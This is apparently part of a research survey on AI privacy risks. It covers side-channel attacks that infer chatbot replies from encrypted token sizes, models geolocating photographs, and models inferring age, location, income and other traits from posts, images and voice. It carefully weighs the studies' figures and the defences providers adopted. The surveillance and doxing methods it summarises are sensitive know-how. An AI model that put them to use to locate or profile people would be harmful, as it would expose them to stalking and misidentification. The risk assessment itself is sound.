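size of encrypted message = size of original + a constant.

An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can therefore record message sizes and times without breaking the encryption. This was a known problem for web browsing long before chatbots. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 websites visited through Tor, a network designed to hide which sites its users visit. Traffic patterns leaked about 6.6 bits of information about which site was visited, and identifying one site in 100 takes 6.64 bits.

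A chatbot's language model produces its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. The sizes of the encrypted messages then reveal the length of each token.

Lengths alone leave many possibilities open. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) point out, for example, that a sentence in which someone has a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun can be completed grammatically in nearly 800,000 ways. To choose among such candidates, they retrained a small language model to turn sequences of lengths into text, using replies from OpenAI's GPT-4 as training data. The model used each reconstructed sentence as context for the next.

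Weiss and colleagues summarise the result as reconstructing 27% of replies and inferring the topic of 53%. These figures describe only the first segment of a reply, roughly its opening sentence. Whole replies were much harder:

| Result for 10,000 GPT-4 replies | First segment | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Topic counted as recovered | 52.8% | 38.0% |
| Very close in meaning | 27.1% | 8.8% |
| Every character correct | 12.9% | 1.1% |

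The standard for recovering a topic was also generous. The researchers scored how similar each reconstructed text was in meaning to the original and set the threshold for success at 0.5. One reply about the effect of alcohol on liver function came out as a sentence about its effect on sleep patterns. It scored 0.66 and counted as a success, although an eavesdropper would have learned the wrong health concern.

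Much of the attack's success came from training the model on the chatbot's style of writing. Success on the first segment fell from 53% to 28% for topics unlike those in the training data, and to 5% when the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies. When they gave GPT-4 the lengths and an explanation of the task, it succeeded 0.07% of the time. A general-purpose model of early 2024 could therefore almost never do this task without retraining, which turned it into a specialised tool.

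On live traffic, success ranged from 18% to 53% depending on the service and how it grouped tokens. The model also worked on Microsoft's Copilot without having been trained on Copilot's replies.

### Detecting a topic

An eavesdropper may only want to know who is asking about a forbidden subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to detect one topic, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages. They collected replies from 28 commercially hosted models to 100 phrasings of a question on that topic and to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They tested the classifiers on phrasings not used in training.

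The researchers measured success by averaging precision over all levels of recall, so that a perfect classifier would score 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper puts the bar for those 17 at 98%, but its own results show only 12 above that.)

These scores come from data in which nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. Such conversations would be a tiny fraction of real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results for one target conversation per 10,000 others. For 17 models, they report that an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision.

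That 100% rests on very little data. For several models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background questions, a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce exactly that drop. So "100%" probably means there were no false alarms in a test of that size, which can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 800. At that rate, an eavesdropper catching a fifth of the target conversations would get about 60 false alarms for each correct detection.

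McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively. The background questions were also a random mix, so it is unclear whether the classifiers could separate money laundering from a related subject such as tax fraud. But an eavesdropper could gather more training data, which improved accuracy in McDonald and Bar Or's tests, or watch the same user over many conversations.

Later work suggests that the leak extends beyond one topic. *NetEcho* (2025) reports recovering both topics and part of the wording of replies, though users' prompts were harder to recover. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their classifiers were 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of request a user had made, and 97.7% accurate at identifying which model was answering.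 For teams of AI agents, the classifiers were up to 90.7% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of task the team was doing.

Those results come from a closed test, in which every exchange belonged to a category the classifier knew. The test used only 60 different prompts, each sent 100 times to each model. The researchers also ran the models on their own server, so the figures don't measure the protections that commercial providers have added.

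### What providers changed

Weiss and colleagues began notifying companies in February 2024, and most fixed the problem within a month. Perplexity, WriteSonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not replied after six weeks of messages. *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* announced the fix by the internet company Cloudflare, which pads each token with text of random length so that the size of a message no longer reveals the token's length.

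Providers were warned about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never answered. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) says that OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece of a reply, and that Mistral's change has a similar effect.

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences. Padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% for a model hosted by Microsoft. For a model hosted by OpenAI, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and mixing in fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Grouping worked better on most of the other models they tried, but it makes text appear in bursts. Fake messages avoid the bursts but double or triple the traffic.

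Microsoft considers its padded service no longer a practical target, even though these reductions look small. The projections give that view some support. Models that scored between 90% and 94% without any added defence were already poor targets for rare-topic surveillance, because an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations would have a precision of 2.3% or less. A better classifier could change this, since padding hides message sizes but not timing.

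A service could remove most of the signal by sending each reply in one piece, but users would have to wait longer to start reading. Microsoft suggests that people worried about eavesdropping choose such a service where one exists, use a VPN, and avoid sensitive subjects on networks they don't trust.

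## How precisely can models locate a photograph?

General-purpose models have mostly done badly on raw motion readings, but they are much better with photographs. In a September 2026 test by the AI developer Anthropic, the best model's guesses were within 37 kilometres of the right spot for half the photos, and within one kilometre for about a quarter. Pictures taken around people's homes are harder to place, and a low typical error doesn't mean that a model can locate a particular home.

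### Clues in the background

Phones often save GPS coordinates inside a photo file, but deleting them doesn't hide the location if the picture itself shows where it was taken. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide* warns that most people don't know widely available AI tools can find a location from the picture alone.

Plants, building styles and the side of the road people drive on suggest a region, while a street sign or the name of a shop suggests a particular place. Bits can measure how much each clue narrows down the location, just as they measure how much a personal detail narrows down a crowd. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so locating a photograph to within one kilometre takes about 25 bits. Traffic on the left provides only two or three of those bits, but a pub's name can provide nearly all of them if no other pub shares it.

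In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) categorized the clues that models mentioned when explaining their guesses. Signs and written language helped both models and people a great deal. Plants were a common but difficult clue, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used them better than people did. The errors of GPT-4o and the human volunteers were only weakly correlated (0.196), so a picture that is hard for a person may be easy for a model. The researchers caution that a model's explanation may leave out the clues that actually determined its answer.

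### How a specialised system guesses

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a specialised classifier of the same name, trained on 400,000 images from 100,000 Google Street View locations. The classifier divides the world into cells that mostly follow administrative borders, since road markings and signs often change there. It estimates how likely the photo is to have been taken in each cell.

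An ordinary classifier would treat a guess in the next cell as no better than a guess on another continent. To avoid this, the researchers gave each cell *i* a target score during training of

yᵢ = exp(−(dᵢ − d)/τ),

where dᵢ is the distance from the photo's true location to the centre of cell *i*, d is the distance to the centre of the correct cell, and τ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Cells near the correct one therefore earn partial credit. In the last step, PIGEON compares the photo with training images from the likeliest cells and answers with the location of the closest match. It can therefore only ever name a place that is in its training data.

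PIGEON identified the right country for 92% of 5,000 new locations, with a median error of 44 kilometres. Only 5% of its guesses were within one kilometre of the true location. Over 458 matches of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of Street View scenes, it had a lower error than the top 0.01% of players.

PIGEON used four views from each location, which together covered a full circle. In a simpler version, using one view instead of four raised the median error from 61 to 131 kilometres. The researchers trained a related model, PIGEOTTO, on about 4.5 million ordinary photos from Flickr and Wikipedia so that it could work from a single picture. Its median error ranged from 71 to 415 kilometres depending on the test set.

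PIGEOTTO located 10–15% of photos to within one kilometre on four older test sets, but only 0.7% on a set of Street View images. In the older sets, 58–77% of the photos came from within 100 metres of a training photo, compared with 8% in the Street View set. Much of its street-level accuracy therefore probably depends on places that many people have already photographed. Haas and colleagues withheld the weights of PIGEON and PIGEOTTO because of the risk of misuse.

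A general-purpose model can read a sign, connect it with other facts and answer with any coordinates, without a map divided into cells or a library of reference photos. In an example from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), its model Mythos 5 correctly placed the Stag's Head pub in Cape Town. Two weaker models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, focused on a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, though Opus 5 answered Melbourne.

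Reasoning in steps also lets one mistake cause others. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that when a model got a photo's location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

### The release of o3

Models' ability to locate photographs became widely known after OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke credits the journalist Kelsey Piper with noticing that o3 could sometimes locate a nondescript beach photo. Others soon tried it with their own pictures.

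Earlier models could locate photos too. According to heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, the difference was that ChatGPT now examined parts of an image more closely and searched the web using what it found. OpenAI's announcement described this kind of image reasoning but didn't mention finding locations. The researcher Alan Ritter told Georgia Tech that OpenAI had dismissed concerns about an earlier model, GPT-4 Vision, locating photos, saying that it could recognise little beyond cities and famous monuments. Ritter's team found that such models were among the best available at locating photos.

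The system card (safety report) that OpenAI (2025) published with o3 contains no test of photo location, but it does include two related tests. In one, o3 refused to identify people in photos every time for ordinary requests and 95% of the time for adversarial ones. The other checked whether o3 refused to make "ungrounded" inferences, such as guessing a woman's job from her picture. Neither test covers location guesses, which concern a place rather than a person's identity and may be well supported by the picture.

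The early demonstrations were exciting but weak evidence. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a five-round match in which o3 narrowly outscored a strong player, although the player's guess was closer in three rounds. ChatGPT's memory could also distort a casual test. Willison had to turn it off to stop ChatGPT from using details from earlier conversations (*Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, 2025).

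### Street scenes and social-media photos

Jay and colleagues ran a larger test two months before o3 came out. They collected 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries, all within 10 kilometres of a city's coordinates, and gave each model one image at a time. OpenAI's o1 did best, with a median error of 183 kilometres. It named the right country 85% of the time but the right city only 14%. Eight volunteers with little or no GeoGuessr experience, including the researchers, had a median error of 3,737 kilometres.

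Letting a model look around the scene helped, as it had with PIGEON. The mean error of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, fell by 31% after five guesses with new views. Adding results from Google Lens, which searches the web for similar images, seemed to make GPT-4o much worse. Its median error rose from 197 to 368 kilometres, and its accuracy at naming the country reportedly fell from 80% to 4%. The 4% seems more likely to be a fault in recording the answers than a real result, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar median error in the main test and named the right country 71% of the time.

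*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on four sets of images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best overall. It placed 61% of photos resembling social-media posts within one kilometre, but only 19–23% of photos from two Flickr collections. On street views from around the world, it placed 12% within 100 kilometres.

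About 85% of the social-media-style pictures contained written text, which helps explain the high score. The 61% may also be based on only about 100 photos. The collection has 1,000, but all 25 models' scores on it are whole percentages, which would be an unlikely coincidence with a much larger sample. With 100 photos, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 70%.

The street-view result is much worse than Jay and colleagues' results. GPT-4o placed half of their images within 216 kilometres, but only 6% of the street-view images within 100 kilometres. The street-view set includes more rural scenes, which may account for part of the gap. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a test of ten models, found that success depended mainly on urban settings, outdoor and street-level views, and recognisable landmarks. The models also did better in North America and Western Europe than in regions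 with less data.

Refusals make these rankings harder to interpret. In Grainge and colleagues' test, o3 gave no usable coordinates for 33% of images and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, gave none for 61%, often because they declined to help. Yet o3 had the highest average accuracy at naming the city. Its low score for guesses within one kilometre is therefore partly due to missing coordinates, which makes the score a weaker measure of what the model could work out.

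### Photos taken at home

Most test photos show streets or landmarks. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photos in six Californian cities to imitate the pictures people post of themselves and their homes. They staged more than 100 of the scenes. They scored the models' guesses using California's legal definition of precise location, a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres).

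For comparison, 268 people recruited online guessed where the same photos were taken. They could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of locating photos. The table shows some of the results when each model gave one guess.

| | Photos answered | Median error when answering | Within 564 m, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 99% | 37 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
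| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 89% | 31 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

The strongest models located two to three times as many photos as the people did. This may overstate how much the models would help a stalker, who would probably try harder than someone paid to complete an online task. GPT-4o did no better than the people over the whole set. It appears the most precise only because it answered so few questions.

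Photos of more private scenes were harder to locate. The share that models placed within 564 metres of the true location was about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for pictures of a person in public, and about 3 points lower again for pictures of a person at home. The researchers also tested whether models could locate photos from reflections, after a 2019 case in which a stalker reportedly found a Japanese singer's home from a reflection in her eyes. On average, the models located only 3.5% of these photos.

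These rates don't apply to the average selfie. Luo and colleagues deliberately included identifying features such as house numbers, and they worked mostly in California, which *From Pixels to Places* names as one of the places models do best.

### Anthropic's 6,000 photos

Anthropic's 2026 test is larger and covers newer models. It used 6,000 photos from across the continents, drawn from a public Flickr collection with accurate coordinates. Anthropic removed pictures that gave no hint of a location, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no access to photo metadata, web search or any other tool.

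| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

The photos had been online for years, so a model might have seen some of them in training along with their locations. To check for memorisation, Anthropic repeated the test with photos from after the models' training data ended. It reports a similar pattern but gives no figures.

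That check can't show how the models would do in places that few people photograph. Even if a picture of a famous square is new, a model may have seen thousands of others of the same square. The collection also supplied two of the older test sets on which PIGEOTTO did much better at street level than on Street View. Mythos Preview could score well below 23.7% on pictures of quiet residential streets.

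Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. It had no human results for its own photos, so it used the GeoGuessr matches from Haas and colleagues' study for comparison. In those matches, the median error was 151 km for the top division, 174 km for the next and 1,714 km for the much weaker Gold division.

This comparison is only a proxy because the players and the models saw different pictures. The players could turn and move around in Street View scenes, which gave them more information than a single photo. But people usually photograph things that interest them, whereas a Street View car also records miles of ordinary road. GeoGuessr rounds also get harder as a match goes on.

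The choice of photos can easily change the median error by more than the gap between Mythos Preview and the top players. PIGEOTTO's median error was almost six times as high on its hardest test set as on its easiest. Researchers would have to test models and experts on the same photos to find out whether the models are better.

### Has progress been steady?

The investigative group Bellingcat tested OpenAI's and Google's chatbots on locating photographs in 2023 and found that they struggled, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). In June 2025 Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its staff's travel photos and compared their results with those of Google Lens. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens, and the other models did worse.

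Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 24 models, dropping five photos that it had since published as a precaution against memorisation. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode, a search tool built on a Gemini model, came first. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high, the winner in June. For a photo of a Dutch beach hotel near a Ferris wheel, most of the older models at least named the right country, while GPT-5's more powerful versions answered France.

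Bellingcat tested only 20 photos, so a few lucky guesses could change how the models ranked. Luo and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5, which located more of their photos than either o3 or o4-mini. They used OpenAI's API, while Bellingcat used a ChatGPT subscription, so differences between the products may explain some of the disagreement.

Goedecke's 2026 test gives stronger evidence of a decline. It used 200 mostly outdoor images from three public websites:

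| Model | Median error | Photos within 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83 km | 109 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 km | 74 of 200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 157 km | 77 of 200 |

The gap is too large to be luck. Some of the images may have been in the training data, but that wouldn't obviously favour the oldest of the three models. Goedecke also tested a long set of instructions that many users had credited with o3's success, but o3's median error was slightly worse with them, at 102 kilometres.

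So OpenAI's models have not improved steadily, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was slightly less accurate than the earlier Mythos Preview. A developer that trains a new model mainly for other work, such as coding, may unintentionally weaken its ability to locate photographs. The best results have still improved a great deal since 2023, but it isn't safe to assume that a new model is better or worse than its predecessor without testing it.

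Open models are also improving. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open-source AI geolocation to near-parity with top commercial models* describes a system, developed by Tencent and several Chinese universities, that zooms in on details and searches the web. Its developers aimed to match Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Anthropic's test, Kimi K3 placed almost as many photos within one kilometre as Opus 5 did.

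Testing every new model on the same set of photos would show the trend more clearly. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* comes close, since it keeps results for retired models and covers both street scenes and users' own photos. But it tested most models on at most about 100 images per map, and some expensive models on as few as 20.

### From kilometres to a front door

A circle with a radius of 37 kilometres covers about 4,300 square kilometres, more than two and a half times the area of Greater London. Even guesses that were always within 37 kilometres would identify a metropolitan area but not a home.

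The median error also doesn't show how close the best guesses are. Models tend either to recognise a place or to miss it by a long way, and the median depends only on the middle guess. In Anthropic's test, Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photos within one kilometre. Opus 5's median error was about five times Mythos Preview's, but Opus 5 placed only a quarter fewer photos within that distance. The share of very close guesses is more relevant to the risk of stalking.

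Even a guess within one kilometre leaves many possible homes. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, about 16,000 people live in a circle of that radius. California's 564-metre radius would contain about 5,000. Finding an address would require a much closer match or additional information, such as the person's name. The reported results of these tests don't include how often a model identified the right building.

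Even a rough location can do harm. It may be enough to show that someone has moved to another city to escape an abusive partner, or that a person who claimed to be at home was at a protest. A searcher who already knows the person's town also needs much less information from the photo than a model that has to search the whole world.

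## What can models infer about a person from ordinary posts, images and speech?

People's writing often reveals what town they live in, even if they never name it. From casual posts, general-purpose models can infer a person's location, age and occupation about as well as a careful human reader, and far more cheaply. They are worse at inferring income, and most of what they infer from voice alone is unreliable.

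### How one comment narrows down a city

Suppose someone posts, "The haar was so thick this morning that I couldn't see the castle from the tram." The comment doesn't name a place, but *haar* is a word for sea fog that people use mainly on the east coast of Scotland and in north-east England, home to perhaps five million people. The word alone narrows down the world's population about 1,600-fold, which is between 10 and 11 bits of information. Many European cities have a tram and a castle, but on that coast the tram points to Edinburgh. Edinburgh has about half a million residents, so the comment supplies 14 of the 33 bits needed to single out one person.

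The guess could still be wrong, because a tourist might have written the same sentence. More comments would help to settle it.

A language model can make this inference without special training, because it has already read about haars, trams and thousands of other local details.

### Real Reddit profiles

The standard starting point is the test in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which used 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Then they gave the comments to nine language models.

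OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling, and they estimate that the model did the work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. Unlike GPT-4, the researchers could search the web and see which forum each comment came from. In 51 cases they needed the forum's name to find the answer, and GPT-4 got many of those right from the comments alone.

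The 85.5% is best read as how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about facts those readers could find, not as the share of a stranger's profile it can fill in. The researchers scored it only on the 1,066 facts they felt reasonably sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 that a complete set of profiles would contain. They also chose forums where people tend to discuss themselves. They never checked the answers with the users, so when GPT-4 and the researchers made the same mistake, it counted as a success.

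Some users had stated where they lived. To test how much GPT-4 relied on this, the researchers used commercial software to remove place names and other explicit details from the comments. GPT-4 still identified about 55% of locations correctly from the remaining clues, down from about 86%.

GPT-4 also beat every earlier system on a 2018 contest dataset for profiling Twitter users, even though those systems were specialised classifiers built for this kind of narrow task.

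A further experiment tested whether a chatbot could draw out such facts in conversation. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and 20 invented users who were trying not to reveal anything, and the chatbot guessed 59% of the facts correctly. This is weaker evidence because no people took part and the chatbot's 68% accuracy in guessing users' sex is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

### Invented users and automated profiling

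Publishing the Reddit profiles would have exposed the people in them, so other researchers couldn't repeat the test. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) introduced a substitute called SynthPAI. They wrote profiles for 300 invented people with GPT-4's help and had language models discuss everyday topics in character, without stating the personal facts outright. The models produced 7,823 comments, and a person then checked what personal information each one revealed.

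People could barely tell the synthetic comments from real Reddit comments. Forty people who tried were right 51.9% of the time. They judged 79% of the synthetic comments and 83% of the real ones to be written by humans.

GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI, about ten points lower than on the real profiles. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute much of the gap to real people being more careless than the invented ones. SynthPAI is useful because the researchers chose the right answers and therefore know them. But language models wrote the clues, which may make them easy for other language models to find.

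A test that asks a model a single question about a block of text can understate what a determined user would get from it. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system in which several copies of a language model divide up the work of collecting a user's posts, extracting facts and resolving contradictions. On SynthPAI, putting GPT-4 into AutoProfiler raised average accuracy by 9 points over GPT-4 in the older one-question method, while replacing GPT-4 with the newer GPT-5 in that older method raised it by only about 2.

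Du and colleagues also ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had each written an average of 857 posts and comments. It produced about 86 facts per person. More than half concerned sensitive matters such as health or family trouble, but fewer than 5% of users had revealed an explicit identifier. Users who shared the most sensitive details tended to share the fewest identifying details, which suggests that many people manage their anonymity with some care.

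Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these facts and agreed with every one that AutoProfiler had marked as confident, but they could judge only whether a user's posts supported the claim, not whether it was true. On Twitter, where they could compare the results with public information about celebrities, academics and doctoral students, accuracy ranged from 82% to 91% depending on the model and the group. Profiling one Twitter account with GPT-4 cost $0.59 and took about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a person.

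### Photographs without people in them

A picture of a room can reveal more than where the room is. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, give the example of a student's bedroom with a Green Bay Packers logo on the wall, which suggests a link to Wisconsin. They collected Reddit images and labelled 554 facts about the people who posted them, dropping any label that contradicted the poster's comments. Nine-tenths of the labels came from images with no people in them.

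GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, got 77.6% of the facts right, and 76.4% when no part of a person was visible. The best open-weight model reached 66.4%. Human labelling took about 40 hours, worth $1,400, while GPT-4V processed the whole set in five minutes for $12.

The table shows the percentage of facts that models got right in four of these tests.

| Attribute | Reddit comments (GPT-4) | SynthPAI (GPT-4) | SynthPAI (AutoProfiler with GPT-5) | Reddit images (GPT-4V) |
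|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 95.7 | 94.5 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | 94.8 | – |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 92.5 | 69.2 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 87.0 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 74.4 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 97.5 | 77.4 |
| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 83.5 | 77.8 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 78.9 | 46.3 |

Income was inferred least accurately in all four. People rarely mention their pay, and people with very different incomes can own the same sofa. The ranking is consistent, but the exact figures are uncertain. The Reddit comments supplied only 40 incomes to guess, so the true accuracy there could plausibly be between 47% and 76%.

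The rows also differ in difficulty, since sex has two possible answers here and location has many. The 87% for locating people from images uses a lenient standard that counts the right country as correct even when the researchers knew the city or state. GPT-4V scored about 59% on the stricter standard.

Later work uses whole photo albums. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a dataset for profiling a person, including their health and psychological traits, from several photographs at once.

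### Voices

Speech carries information in its sound as well as its words. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models could infer eight attributes of a speaker from 22,064 audio clips, mostly taken from public lectures. They checked that the attributes could not be inferred from transcripts alone.

The nine models that the researchers class as open-source recognised a speaker's gender with an average accuracy of 93%. They did poorly on everything else, averaging 43% for health status, 31% for age, about 26% for income and accent, 25% for weight and 15% for education. A few models did much better on particular attributes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 54% of accents, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly identified 61% of incomes and 58% of education levels.

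The researchers conclude that models clearly beat random guessing, but for each attribute they compared guessing with the best of the 13 models, which makes the ability look more general than it is. Lecturers are also an unusual group on which to test inferences about education and income.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-4o's audio version identified gender only 4% of the time, but it declined to answer 63% of those questions. Yet *The Model Hears You* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could infer a speaker's gender and emotional state from voice, and even recognise particular people. Most other audio models rarely refuse. *AudioTrust* (2025) found that the majority of those it tested would answer questions about a speaker's age or ethnicity.

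Background noise and manner of speaking may add further clues. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) paired an audio model with a language model that questioned it and checked its reasoning. Together, they scored 10 to 41 percentage points higher than the audio model alone. But part of the data came from television dramas. An actor playing a wealthy banker tries to sound like one, so a model could score well by recognizing how television portrays bankers.

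### Locating people from a week of tweets

Anthropic's September 2026 evaluation, which included the 6,000 photographs, also tested whether models could find someone's home from text. It used a public collection of tweets from 2010 with coordinates. Anthropic hid the coordinates, replaced all usernames, and kept 1,697 users with a clear home, defined as the small area where they tweeted most. The models received one week of each user's posts and could search the web, but not for the posts themselves.

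Mythos Preview had the lowest median error, at 20.1 kilometres, followed by Mythos 5 at 20.9 and Opus 5 at 21.7. The open-weight Kimi K3 came next at 26.4, ahead of GLM 5.2 at 31.0 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at 31.3. Always guessing New York City would have given a median error of 727 kilometres. A separate check found no sign that the models had memorised the collection.

Guesses much closer than 20 kilometres were rare. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic looked at what had given them away:

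- 95 had mentioned something explicit, such as a street, a postcode, a named venue or a university hall of residence.
- 17 had given only indirect clues, such as dialect, slang, local radio stations, transit lines and sports teams.
- 23 were mostly lucky. The model had worked out the metropolitan area and answered with the centre of a city, and the user happened to live nearby.

Inferring a neighbourhood from a turn of phrase, which is the kind of inference people find most unsettling, worked for 1% of users. The 8% is a combined score, and any single model would have found fewer. But a week is a short time, and someone with years of posts has had many more chances to mention a street.

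The six models performed much more similarly than the models in the photograph test, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the ability is now common. It also suspects that its restrictions held the best models back. It expects that models with unrestricted search and several rounds of research would do better and might differ more.

### Can people tell what a post gives away?

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 American adults to predict these inferences. The researchers chose 32 short texts from SynthPAI, each of which let a model infer one of the eight attributes. Each participant read four texts and rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

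On average, people spotted the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Only 8% of participants got all four right, while 14% missed all four, about what guessing would produce. Location was the easiest to foresee, at 67%, and occupation was the hardest, at 21%, well below chance. Some of the texts may partly explain this. In one, a person turning 30 says they are respected more when driving people around, and the correct answer is that they drive a taxi.

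The participants then rewrote each text to block the inference while keeping its meaning. This worked 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. Most people reworded the sentence and left the clue in place. Changing "MBA" to "my degree" hid the writer's qualification, but deleting a nearby mention of careers did not. In a sample of 124 rewrites, rewording worked 37% of the time and replacing a detail with a more general one worked 67% of the time. The researchers had balanced that sample between successes and failures, so the comparison between the two methods is more useful than either percentage.

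Only 44% of participants expressed at least slight concern about all four texts they saw, and 28% had no concern about any. The texts were about invented strangers, which may have made the risk feel remote. But Monteiro, Sanna and Park (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, got a similar reaction when they showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users were more curious than distressed, and they minded advertisers and outside apps using the inferences much more than the chatbot company doing so.

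### Stereotypes and confident mistakes

A sceptic could say that the models are only guessing from stereotypes: a comment about knitting comes from a woman, and a comment about mortgages from someone over 30. There is something to this. A clue changes the odds that a guess is right according to

odds after = odds before × (how common the clue is if the guess is right ÷ how common it is if the guess is wrong).

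If a forum is evenly split between men and women, and women write four times as many comments about knitting as men do, the odds that a woman wrote a given knitting comment are 4 to 1. Guessing "woman" each time would be wrong for one in five of these comments and would misidentify every man who wrote one. A model that ignores the clue is left with the odds it started with, but it can still score well if most people in the test share the most common answer.

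One way to tell these cases apart is to test a model without the evidence. The New York baseline in Anthropic's test does this for location, and the gap between 727 and 20 kilometres is far too large for stereotypes to explain. *HearSay Benchmark* put the same questions to models with empty audio. Qwen3-Omni-Flash and some other capable models changed their answers substantially when given a voice, while weaker models barely changed theirs. One of the weaker models, MERaLION, had the second-highest score on income, at 52%, so a respectable score can come largely from a model's default answers.

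A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. In the survey by Wang, Taft and colleagues, a privacy tool replaced "my wife" with "a family member" in one comment. ChatGPT still inferred that the writer was married, reasoning that people with families are often old enough to be married. The same reasoning would apply to a teenager who mentioned a brother.

Such guesses do the most damage when the attribute is rare. Suppose 5% of a forum's users have some illness, and a model correctly classifies 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy. Among 1,000 users, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so someone who acted on the list would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of the people on it.

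A model's own confidence may be a poor guide to whether its inferences are correct. AutoProfiler gave 98% of its Reddit inferences one of the top two confidence scores on a five-point scale. Many of those facts were probably easy to infer, but on SynthPAI, where the answers are known, the same system with GPT-4 got about a quarter of incomes wrong.

People have little chance to correct such errors. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* points out that a person can ask to see, correct or delete stored data, but can't easily do the same with a conclusion that a model might draw at any time. United Nations University's *Privacy Invasive Inference Capabilities of Large Language Models Uncovered* warns that police or intelligence officers could secretly infer an anonymous commenter's ethnicity. If they got it wrong, the commenter would probably never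 find out.

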